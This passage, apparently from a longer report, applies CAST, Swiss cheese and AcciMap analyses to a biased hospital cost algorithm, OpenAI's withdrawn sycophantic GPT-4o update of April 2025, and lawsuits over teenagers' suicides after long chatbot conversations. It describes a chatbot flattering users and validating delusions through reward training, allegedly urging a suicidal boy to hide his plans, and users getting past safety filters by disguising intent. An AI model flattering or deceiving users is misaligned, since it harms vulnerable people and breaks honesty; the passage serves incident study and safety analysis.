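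The administrators' entry leaves out their interest in saving money. That interest helps explain why a cost forecast seemed a suitable tool to buy, and looking for such reasons is an explicit part of CAST.

### The recommendations

Walsh and Schulker recommend choosing a different label, as Obermeyer's team did. They also recommend including subject experts and diverse panels in design and review, publishing anonymised results of the algorithm's decisions, and exploring other ways to divide the work between people and software.

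The case for review panels is plausible. Researchers had known for at least two decades that the health system spends less on Black patients than on others with the same needs, so a specialist in health disparities might have objected to the label. Kroll and colleagues draw a parallel with pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood and are mostly far less accurate on darker skin. Earlier studies had judged the error acceptable, and Black engineers did much of the work that led to a formal US warning in 2021.

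But medical expertise alone does not guarantee that a team will avoid using cost as the label, because non-profit hospitals, academic groups and government agencies also built or used algorithms that predict cost. Kroll and colleagues add that the link between diversity and safety needs more empirical study. A panel at Optum would have helped only if a member had questioned the label and managers had been willing to change it.

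This case shows that published evidence can quickly reach someone with the power to act. The study appeared on 24 October 2019, and New York's financial and health departments wrote to UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, the next day, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *New York investigates UnitedHealth algorithm after racial bias claims*. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that the departments told the company to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory or stop using it.

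However, routine statistics might attract less attention than an article in *Science*, and the choice of statistics matters. If a hospital had published predicted and actual costs by race, the algorithm would have looked fair. To expose the problem, the hospital would have had to publish patients' health by race at each level of risk.

Few studies, if any, appear to have tested these organisational remedies on medical algorithms. A systematic review sponsored by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality grouped attempts to reduce racial disparities into eight strategies, all of which change the algorithm or its data, for example by removing race, adding other variables or replacing the outcome it predicts. One reason may be that retraining a model is much easier than running a trial of review panels.

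### A doctor in the loop

Optum confirmed the researchers' results but called their conclusion "misleading". It said the cost model was only one of many elements in choosing patients, and that the most important was "the doctor's expertise", according to a news story in the AI Incident Database.

Obermeyer and colleagues had already tested how much that expertise helped. The patients who actually joined the programme were 19.2 percent Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If it had instead chosen the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band of scores, the figure would have been 26.9 percent. The actual decisions therefore achieved about a tenth of the possible improvement:

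(19.2 − 18.3) / (26.9 − 18.3) ≈ 0.10.

Walsh and Schulker propose giving doctors a larger role, with software that could give them a recommendation or a score, highlight risk factors, or audit their decisions. They warn that such designs would work "only if doctors don't have the same bias".

Doctors and the algorithm could easily share a bias, because doctors' decisions help determine costs. Suppose a doctor refers Black patients to specialists less often than equally ill White patients. The Black patients' costs will be lower, the software will learn to give such patients lower scores, and the doctor will then review those scores using background information taken partly from the same insurance claims. The doctor and the algorithm are therefore not independent safeguards, just as the pharmacy's filter and pharmacist were not when both relied on the same dosing table.

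However, the enrolment figures do not prove that the doctors were biased. The doctors may have trusted the score too much. Administrative factors also affected enrolment, such as which practice a patient attended and whether their insurance had been continuous. These explanations require different remedies, since an audit might correct a doctor's bias but would not change an insurance rule. Showing doctors the same patient files with and without the scores could help to distinguish between these explanations.

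Walsh and Schulker also overstate the algorithm's authority in saying that everyone above the 97th percentile was enrolled automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues say that the software automatically identified these patients for enrolment, but that enrolment largely reflected doctors' responses and administrative factors. Doctors already used background information to consider everyone above the 55th percentile, so several of the proposed designs resemble what the hospital had.

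A more promising design would show doctors a forecast of illness alongside the cost score. The 26.9 percent figure gives an idea of what this could achieve if doctors followed the forecast, though they might ignore it. A hospital could build the forecast from its own medical records without waiting for Optum.

### Outside the diagram

Walsh and Schulker's control structure has no regulator, although New York's officials had the authority to intervene. It also leaves out Optum's managers and the bodies that evaluate Optum's products. One of those bodies, the Society of Actuaries, is particularly important because it measures accuracy by cost, so a developer who switched from predicting cost to predicting illness could expect a worse result. In Obermeyer's experiments, that switch reduced the highest-risk group's share of costs from 16.5 to 12.1 percent.

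The society could add a test of how well each algorithm predicts illness in Black and White patients. Neither Obermeyer's team nor Walsh and Schulker propose this, but it follows from the facts in the *Science* paper. The test would apply to many competing products, while changing the label at Optum would correct only one.

Walsh and Schulker's study of 100 incidents, which identified 7 kinds of loss and 14 hazards, gives some idea of how common such failures are. The most common losses were death or injury and property damage. These mainly involved AI systems that move, such as vehicles, and often happened because the machine came too close to something. Losses of freedom, income or benefits came mainly from software that supports decisions in courts, workplaces and social services, where the usual hazards were imposing a penalty or withholding a benefit.

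The hospital algorithm fits both groups because it threatened patients' health by withholding a benefit. A hospital buying another AI system could use the list as a starting point for identifying its own hazards. The counts are less informative about causes. Walsh and Schulker conclude that certain unsafe actions and scenarios recur across AI systems, but they present a full CAST analysis of only this case.

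Obermeyer and colleagues give more specific reasons to expect the same mistake elsewhere. Policing algorithms predict recorded crime, which partly reflects how closely the police watch a neighbourhood. Hiring algorithms predict employers' past decisions or supervisors' ratings, which may reflect prejudice. An algorithm could predict any of these accurately and still treat people unfairly.

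## The ChatGPT update withdrawn for flattering its users, 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost immediately that the chatbot praised whatever they wrote, and OpenAI had begun to withdraw the update by 28 April. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests.

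Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a silly example in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation: ChatGPT told a user that a "soggy cereal cafe" "has potential" as a business idea. Other replies were more worrying. CNN (2025) reported that ChatGPT answered "I am so proud of you" to a user who reported giving up medication and having a spiritual awakening. Fortune described the chatbot encouraging another user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". These examples come from users' own posts, and OpenAI declined to comment on the medication case, according to Gerken in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. Neither of OpenAI's two explanations of the update includes a figure for how often the model behaved this way.

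OpenAI watched the early results over the weekend, and late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Although the company acted quickly, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so a fault that lasted a few days could reach many of them.

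### Two explanations in one week

After completing the rollback, OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 2 May it published a much longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Causes in training | Too much focus on short-term feedback | A new reward based on users' ratings, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal |
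| Causes in review | None | No release test for sycophancy; a user trial that measured the wrong things; a decision to launch despite testers' doubts |
| Other causes | None | Too little attention to people who sought personal advice |
| Remedies in training | More weight on long-term satisfaction; training and system prompts that discourage sycophancy | None listed |
| Remedies in review | More testing by users; broader evaluations | Sycophancy tests; power to block a launch over behaviour; an optional "alpha" trial; more weight for expert testers |
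| Remedies for users | A choice of personalities; more ways to give feedback | Notice of even subtle updates, with their known limitations |

The software developer Simon Willison had called the first text "relatively thin". Willison (2025) welcomed the second and compared it to a good postmortem of a service outage. The first text gives a single cause, although some of its remedies go further, as Amazon's did after the Kiro outage. The second extends the explanation to the whole review process. OpenAI now said that users' ratings had probably amplified the problem, but it did not say whether it would keep training on them, which leaves a gap in its list of improvements.

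OpenAI's early assessment was that several training changes, not just too much feedback, may have combined to make the model sycophantic. The changes were meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial by itself.

A simplified example shows how this can happen. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. Let P be a response's score on the main signal, U its score for user approval, and w the weight on approval. The total reward is

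R = (1 − w)P + wU.

OpenAI has not published its weights, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an honest response scores P = 0.8 and U = 0.6, while a flattering one scores P = 0.6 and U = 0.9. The flattering response earns the higher reward once w exceeds 0.4. If w starts at zero and two changes each raise it by 0.25, either change alone leaves the honest response ahead, 0.75 to 0.675. Both together raise w to 0.5, and the flattering response wins, 0.75 to 0.70. Testing each change separately can therefore miss the problem. OpenAI tests many of its adjustments separately before combining them, so it depends on the final review to reveal how they interact.

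Some later accounts return to a single cause. *M-CARE* (2026), a set of 20 case reports on AI behaviour modelled on medical ones, attributes the episode to a badly calibrated feedback loop that gave too much weight to immediate satisfaction. That may well explain why the model became sycophantic, but not how it passed review. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, are more careful about the mechanism, noting that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. They classify it as a "system factor", a problem in how developers built the AI. Their four kinds of system factor are training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompts, and the code that connects a model to its tools. A decision to launch fits none of these, though they acknowledge that the list is incomplete.

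### The review as layers of defence

Nobody appears to have published a Swiss cheese or CAST analysis of this update, so both analyses here are new reconstructions. The table treats the steps in OpenAI's second explanation as layers.

| Layer | Result in April 2025 | Did it rely on user approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signals | The main signal had held sycophancy in check, but the new one weakened it | Yes, in the new signal |
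| Offline tests, run on prepared questions | Results generally looked good, but no test tracked sycophancy | Not directly |
| Safety tests | They dealt mostly with malicious users, and also covered questions about suicide and health | No |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off | No |
| Trial with a small number of users | The users seemed to like the model | Yes |
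| Launch decision | OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the testers' doubts | Yes |

The reward signals, the user trial and the launch decision were not independent, because all three relied on users' approval as a sign of quality. A model trained to please people will probably do well in a trial that measures whether they are pleased. OpenAI then used that result as a reason to dismiss the testers' concerns.

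The trial may also have helped to select the fault. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of the update and narrowed them to a handful that scored well on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tried these on users. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back daily. If HH flattered people more than the other versions did, that could have helped it win. The trial would then be another defence that did damage, like the automatic system at Moerdijk, and the slices cannot represent a defence of that kind.

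The offline tests had a different weakness, in that none was designed to detect sycophancy. OpenAI could have designed one that was, since the Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its competitor Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, agrees that the company should have had such a test but asks what it would have shown.

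A sycophancy test would have prevented the incident only if someone had been willing to hold back a popular model over a bad result. OpenAI already had some tests for hallucination (confident false statements) and deception, but it had used them more to track progress than to block releases. The promised test and the promised power to block a launch therefore depend on each other, although the test is much easier to announce and check.

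That left the expert testers as the only layer that detected a problem without relying on users' approval. They could advise against the launch, but their doubts did not block it.

### What CAST would add

In a CAST analysis, the hazard could be that ChatGPT encourages people in false beliefs or dangerous choices. The safety constraint would be that OpenAI must not release a model that does this, and must find out quickly if it has. The second explanation already covers much of this analysis. Newspaper reporting adds detail about the people involved, but some links between their actions remain inferences.

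| Question | Documented | Inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Who could approve the launch? | Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was overseeing the update | That Turley made the final decision |
| What standing did testers' doubts have? | OpenAI launched despite them | That managers found numbers easier to defend than a tester's judgement |
| Was there commercial pressure? | How often people returned had become an important measure by April 2025 | That this pressure decided the launch |
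| Did reports from troubled users reach anyone? | In March, executives received strange emails from users, and chief executive Sam Altman asked colleagues to look into them | That a faster response would have stopped the April update |

OpenAI and the New York Times describe the testers' warning differently. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in the Times that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without making it a formal test result. The difference matters because testers with only a vague feeling would have needed a better way to investigate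 it, while testers who had identified the fault would have needed the authority to stop the release.

CAST also requires an explanation of why launching seemed reasonable. OpenAI expected a fairly subtle update, the tests looked good, and the users in the trial liked it. Some testers felt uneasy, but how much weight that deserved depends on how often testers had felt the same about earlier updates that caused no trouble, which OpenAI has not said. If they objected to every release, overruling them once more was an understandable mistake, and giving them a veto would stop many good updates too.

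The evidence of commercial pressure is stronger for the period as a whole than for this decision. In early 2023, Turley had introduced measures of how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial inside the company. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended tracking return rates, saying they show that the product is "useful enough to come back to". This is a fair point about most software, but OpenAI had evidence that it might not hold for all ChatGPT users. In the autumn of 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way, daily use was not clear evidence that the chatbot was helping.

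Staff had also warned about the training method. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), a Wall Street Journal article with passages reproduced on a page by ziyunli, reports that ChatGPT showed people pairs of responses millions of times a day and that OpenAI trained GPT-4o on their choices. Because the model was so popular, engineers kept using these signals in later updates, although some employees had warned that relying on them too much could make the model unsafe. The thumbs-up ratings added in April were therefore a new form of an older practice. A CAST analyst would ask who received those warnings and why they changed so little.

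Feedback from people in trouble was even weaker. The emails in March came from users who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining mysteries of the universe. OpenAI had a team that investigated misuse, but it was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings could not fill this gap, because users drawn into a delusion by the chatbot may rate its replies highly. In its second explanation, OpenAI partly acknowledges the problem by admitting that it had not focused on how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, but it does not mention the March emails.

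These findings suggest two remedies that the second explanation lacks. Turley could have required a written answer to any objection from Model Behavior before a launch, which would have been less disruptive than a veto and made vague doubts more specific. OpenAI's safety team could also have reviewed reports of distress separately from ratings. Requiring written answers might have prevented the April release, while the separate review would more likely have shortened the time people spent using a harmful model, including the one OpenAI restored.

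No outside body appears in OpenAI's account of the launch, and an AcciMap would highlight that absence. Georgetown Law (2025) later proposed audits, independent evaluation and public disclosure to reduce the risks of sycophancy. An auditor would have needed to see the trial results and the testers' comments to help much here, because the published benchmarks would have shown no problem.

### After the rollback

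The rollback removed HH but not all of the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, which it described as more balanced. But Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and these included GG, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. OpenAI did not go back further because GG was better at mathematics, science and coding than the version before it. GG's sycophancy is the best evidence that a faulty April update was only part of the explanation. Hundreds of millions of people went back to a model that was still sycophantic, though less so, and some later had long conversations with ChatGPT that led to lawsuits.

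OpenAI kept some of its promises. It tested GPT-5, released in August 2025, for sycophancy. *Egy korszak véget ér*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5 percent with GPT-4o to under 6 percent with GPT-5. In early measurements from real use, excessive agreement fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying users. All these figures are OpenAI's own. The company also let customers choose among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly".

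The promise to block launches over behaviour is harder to check from outside, since a company has little reason to announce a release it cancelled. OpenAI promised the alpha trial only "in some cases", so a launch without it would not break the promise.

OpenAI came under pressure to please users again when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and many people complained that the new model was colder. Altman then restored GPT-4o for paying users, and in October he announced a version of ChatGPT that could behave more like it, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) recounts. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). Even if OpenAI had stopped training on ratings, its managers would still have learned from complaints and cancelled subscriptions which personality people preferred.

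In October 2025 Turley warned staff that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users and circulated a goal of raising daily use by 5 percent by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals" and wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena, a leaderboard where people choose the better of two answers. Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, interprets this as seeking engagement even at the risk of more sycophancy. The phrase could equally mean interpreting feedback more carefully, as OpenAI had promised in April. But a leaderboard based on preferences has the same weakness as the April trial, and a company aiming for first place has a reason to overlook it.

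Users also continued to complain that ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, though five tests reported in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* indicated otherwise. Other companies' models have the same problem. In 2026 Anthropic used an automatic classifier to examine conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. According to a passage quoted by Willison, the classifier found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations overall, 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality.

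## Deaths after long conversations with chatbots

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after about seven months of conversations with ChatGPT. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. No court has yet decided what caused his death, and nearly all the public information about the conversations comes from the parties to the lawsuit.

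Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for the boy's family, describes a boy who first used ChatGPT for geometry and chemistry homework and by late autumn 2024 was telling it about numbness, anxiety and thoughts of suicide. The complaint alleges that by March he was using ChatGPT for almost four hours a day, and that it gave him practical information about suicide. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT allegedly urged him to keep the sign hidden. OpenAI's moderation software, which scores messages for risk, allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence. According to the complaint, the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week in April, but OpenAI never stopped a conversation.

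OpenAI responded in November 2025 that the full chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause the death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers said Adam had told the chatbot that he had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he used it. They said the chatbot had directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had said people around him ignored his requests for help.

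The case is still open. In the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, a judge grouped it with 11 other lawsuits against OpenAI and paused them all until a trial judge took over. OpenAI had supported the grouping, and Adam's father had opposed it. By October, lawyers expected four more cases to join, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general sued the company that same week. Florida had sued in June.

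In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, sued Character Technologies and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia alleged that her son had become dependent on one of these characters and that Character Technologies had released the app without adequate protection for children. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. In January 2026 CNN reported that both companies had agreed to settle. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) cite that report in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, which includes reports of chatbots and self-harm.

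### A defective product or a prior illness

The Raines' lawyers attribute the death to a defective product. They told Fortune that they would prove OpenAI had rushed the chatbot to market (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). Under strict product liability, they argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, a theory that *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains. In the complaint they list many causes, including design, testing, rule changes and management, but none outside OpenAI. They call the death the "inevitable result" of putting market dominance ahead of safety.

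The causes OpenAI names all lie outside the company. Its lawyers point to Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts and to his conduct. They say he disguised his intentions to get around the safety filters, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. They also say he broke the terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm", according to PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*.

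Neither account fits the clinical research well. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists stressful events, isolation, trauma, several mental illnesses and access to lethal means among the risk factors for suicide. Past self-harm and suicide attempts are the best predictors. According to one theory, people can come to desire suicide when they feel both that they are a burden and that they do not belong. Risk also rises and falls, sometimes within a single conversation.

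Nobody can predict with certainty who will die by suicide. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, said that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk die by suicide over the next couple of years. If Adam was at high risk before he used ChatGPT, that helps explain his death but is far from sufficient, because most people at such risk survive. The same reasoning counts against calling his death "inevitable". In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 850 million users, that is roughly 1.3 million people a week, and the great majority of them also survive.

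In a civil case, the family has to show only that the chatbot's conduct more likely than not contributed to the death. A conversation that discouraged a boy from alerting his family could meet that test even if he was already ill.

OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals is a weaker defence than it sounds. A referral is a control action meant to get the person to someone who can help. If ChatGPT made 100 of them and Adam kept returning with more worrying messages, OpenAI had feedback that the action was not working. The terms of use have a similar problem. If the family's figures are right, OpenAI's software detected forbidden conversations hundreds of times, but no one enforced the ban. Uber likewise banned phones in its test cars but rarely checked the recordings.

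### An AcciMap of the Raine case

Nobody appears to have published an AcciMap of either case, so the one below is a new reconstruction. "Documented" means the organisation concerned or an outside study has stated the fact publicly. "Alleged" means one side asserts it in the lawsuit.

| Level | Factor | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators and law | Chatbot companies had no shared standard for responding to suicidal users | Documented by Saltz and Leibowicz |
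| Regulators and law | Clinicians have an enforceable duty of care; chatbots do not | Documented by Saltz and Leibowicz |
| Family and health services | Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT | Alleged by OpenAI, from his messages |
| Family and health services | People he asked for help ignored him | Alleged by OpenAI, from his messages |
| Family and health services | His parents did not know what he was discussing with ChatGPT | Inferred from the family's complaint |
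| Company management | Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google event | Alleged by the family |
| Company management | New rules told ChatGPT to keep talking about self-harm instead of refusing | Alleged by the family, with quotations from the rules |
| Testing and release | OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to a week | Alleged by the family, from press reports |
| Testing and release | The tests used single questions, not conversations | Inferred by the family's lawyers from a later OpenAI document |
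| Product design | Safeguards can weaken in long conversations | Documented by OpenAI |
| Product design | Repeated warnings led to no intervention | Alleged by the family |
| Conversation | ChatGPT gave dangerous information and discouraged him from alerting his family | Alleged by the family |
| Conversation | Adam disguised his purpose | Alleged by OpenAI |

The best-supported factor is the weakening of safeguards. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post saying that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". Length would matter even without that weakening. If each reply about suicide has a chance p of being dangerous, the chance of at least one dangerous reply among n is

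1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In an invented example where each reply has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a safeguard failure, the chance of at least one failure is 26 percent after 300 replies and 63 percent after 1,000. Adam and ChatGPT eventually exchanged more than 650 messages in a day, according to the family's lawyers, though many would have been about other things. If safeguards also weaken as a conversation goes on, these percentages would be higher.

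Single-question tests would largely miss failures that develop over a long conversation. The lawyers point out that GPT-4o scored 100 percent on single-question tests for self-harm instructions. When OpenAI later tested it in multi-turn conversations, it scored 73.5 percent. Another month of single-question tests would probably have produced the same perfect score, so the rushed launch passes the but-for test only if more time would have led OpenAI to test conversations. OpenAI also had 11 months between the launch and Adam's death to run multi-turn tests.

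In the complaint, the family's lawyers say that in May 2024 OpenAI removed a critical protection by replacing outright refusal with an instruction to give users space "to feel heard and understood" and never to quit the conversation. But Saltz and Leibowicz warn that cutting off a person in crisis may itself do harm. Another alleged rule, which forbade ChatGPT to ask users to clarify their intent, is harder to defend by clinical standards. Crisis lines use a method called QPR (question, persuade, refer), which begins by asking whether the person is thinking of self-harm and has a plan. The family's account implies that a chatbot should refuse, but the clinical evidence favours one that asks about intent and then brings in a person.

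The lawyers also claim that Adam's use "skyrocketed" after OpenAI relaxed its rules again in February 2025. The timing may be a coincidence. A worsening crisis could have caused the same rise, and his flagged messages had started increasing from a low level in December.

Dates also matter in judging whether sycophancy contributed to Adam's death. The complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", but OpenAI was describing the update of late April, two weeks after he died, so that update cannot have contributed. The late March version, which users also found too flattering, might have contributed, although most of his conversations took place before it.

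Comparing the two cases supports the causes placed at the top level of the map. OpenAI sold a general assistant and Character Technologies sold invented companions, yet both faced claims that a teenager had formed an attachment to software that lacked adequate protections. Faults specific to OpenAI, such as the timing of one launch, cannot explain both cases, but the lack of a common standard could have contributed to each. That contribution is still an inference, because nobody knows what a standard written in 2023 would have required.

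### What incident counts can show

News reports make these deaths look like a rapidly growing problem. Mengesha and colleagues tried to measure how often chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage suicide or self-harm when people in the US sought support. The AI Incident Database contained two matching reports for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 12 reports represented between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations, but almost all of these came from two broad reports, one of which was about OpenAI's statistics on its users. The OECD's monitor had 77 matches for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories.

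They therefore made a separate estimate from usage data.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which people sought support | about 4 million | about 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | about 2.4 million | about 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

On these figures, the share of chatbot conversations that were harmful fell, but the total number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. The researchers classify the trend as "mitigating", meaning that harm per use is falling as use rises, but give this classification only a 58.6 percent probability.

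The estimated improvement depends heavily on OpenAI's own grading of its models' answers, because the researchers applied the harmful share from that grading to every chatbot. Companion apps may be quite different. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 conversations between simulated suicidal users and public chatbots. The companion apps Character.AI and Replika averaged 15.1 harmful behaviours per conversation. General chatbots averaged 5.0, ranging from 12.0 for Grok 4.3 to 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5, with GPT-5.5 at 2.1. If companion apps did not improve as ChatGPT did, the estimate for 2025 is too low, especially for teenagers.

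Neither study counts deaths that chatbots caused, nor could a database of deaths. Suppose 50 million people in a country use chatbots, and one person in 10,000 there dies by suicide each year. About 5,000 users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. If chatbots caused 100 deaths and prevented 500, reporters might find some of the deaths they caused but would never hear of the ones they prevented. Incident reports can show how a chatbot can fail, but they cannot establish whether it raises or lowers the suicide rate.

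Slow harms are particularly easy to miss. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025), a study of 499 incidents, notes that incident databases define an incident as a single event. A dependence that develops over seven months is recorded only when it ends in something a newspaper reports.

### Changes since the lawsuits

Companies and lawmakers have already made several changes that the map would recommend.

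| Change the map suggests | Who can make it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tell parents when a child may be in danger | OpenAI | It added parental controls with alerts after the Raines sued |
| Protect users who are children | Chatbot companies | Character.AI ended open-ended chats for under-18s in November 2025; OpenAI began estimating users' ages in January 2026 |
| Respond differently as warnings accumulate | OpenAI's safety team | It began sending conversations with signs of acute distress to slower, more careful models |
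| Test conversations before release | OpenAI's safety team | It published results from conversations of several turns for GPT-5 |
| Set a common standard | Lawmakers | California's SB 243 requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for suicidal users |

The Raines also want a court to order age verification for all users, according to Law Commentary's *Parents Sue OpenAI, Claim ChatGPT Contributed to Teen's Suicide*. This might protect other children, but by the family's account it would not have given OpenAI any new information about Adam, because ChatGPT's memory had already recorded that he was 16. The company needed to respond differently to what it already knew. Parental alerts are one such response, but they work only if a parent has linked the accounts and the software recognises the danger.

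Recognition is harder than the complaint implies. The lawyers cite OpenAI's documentation, which gives its moderation tool an accuracy of up to 99.8 percent. Suppose software could sort all users that well, those with signs of suicidal planning and those without. If 0.15 percent of users show such signs, the share of alerts that are correct is

(0.0015 × 0.998) / (0.0015 × 0.998 + 0.9985 × 0.002) ≈ 0.43.

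More than half the alerts would be false, which with 850 million users means about 1.7 million false alerts a week. Calling the police each time would be dangerous, since Saltz and Leibowicz report that forced intervention can harm people, particularly members of minorities at risk of police violence. The tool also misses people in danger. The lawyers say it gave the last image Adam uploaded a score of zero, although the chatbot's reply indicated that it had understood his purpose.

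Adam's case, however, allegedly involved dozens of high-confidence flags over several months, which are much stronger evidence than a single alert. OpenAI could have sent accounts with that many flags to trained staff before deciding on any drastic action. This remedy comes from combining the alleged flags with what clinicians know about false alarms, and neither the defective-product explanation nor the prior-illness explanation leads directly to it.

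SB 243 may encourage companies to measure the wrong thing. From July 2027, operators must report each year how often they referred users to crisis services, such as the 988 line in the US. By OpenAI's count, Adam's conversations would add more than 100 to that total. Regulators would learn more if operators reported how often a user's warning signs continued after a referral.

The tests by Liao and colleagues suggest that ordinary assistants have improved, though GPT-5.5 still produced at least one harmful behaviour in 48.3 percent of conversations. Each conversation had only 20 turns, following short trials of 10 to 30 turns, so the tests could not show what happens after hundreds, which matters for this case. Another OpenAI model graded the replies, and six experts reviewed the definitions it used but not its verdicts.

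### Whether more causes mean less responsibility

Lawyers for bereaved families have good reason to distrust a long list of causes. Jay Edelson, who represents the Raines, complained that OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else". The list can also affect what a company pays, because a California jury can divide fault by percentages, and a defendant generally pays only its own share of compensation for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a child's companionship. A lawyer quoted in *California Cases to Watch in 2026* observes that courts have yet to settle how to divide fault between AI companies and users. OpenAI's lawyers could use each factor in a 13-factor AcciMap to look for someone else to blame.

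A death can have more than one necessary cause. If this one needed both an existing illness and a chatbot that encouraged secrecy, neither cause makes the other less necessary. OpenAI's defence is wrong to conclude that ChatGPT did not cause the death because the user was already ill. Attributing the death to prior illness also clears OpenAI completely, and it includes fewer causes than the map.

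That reply does not fully answer the objection, because a map of causes does not show how to divide responsibility. An investigator also has to record what each party knew at the time and what it could have done. Adam was a child in distress, and his parents say they did not know about the conversations. If the allegations about the flags are true, OpenAI had both the warnings and the means to act on them, which makes it by far the most responsible. If OpenAI can show that Adam hid his purpose well enough to deceive its systems, its share of the responsibility is smaller. The dispute is then about facts that a court can examine, rather than about which factor should be called the cause.

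The objection is more convincing at the top of the map. Nobody is obviously responsible for "No shared standard", and a legislature that acted too late will not appear in court. An analyst should name the body that could have set the standard or accept that nobody is held responsible for this factor.

### What lawsuits reveal

A second objection is that families learn more by suing than they would from any voluntary inquiry. The Raine case supports this. The lawsuit publicized the alleged moderation scores and led OpenAI to give its own account in court. OpenAI's admission about long conversations appeared in a post on the day the family sued (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025), although the company may have prepared the post earlier. A voluntary inquiry would have depended on OpenAI's willingness to publish evidence against itself.

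But lawsuits also restrict access to evidence. OpenAI filed the chat transcripts under seal and accused the family of quoting them selectively, according to *OpenAI says teen violated TOS using ChatGPT to plan his suicide*. The public can't check either side's account against the full conversations. The order that grouped the cases barred new motions over the exchange of evidence until a trial judge took charge. Because Garcia settled, no jury will decide what caused her son's death. The threat of lawsuits can also discourage cooperation. Saltz and Leibowicz list "legal sensitivity" among the reasons AI companies share little about how they handle suicidal users.

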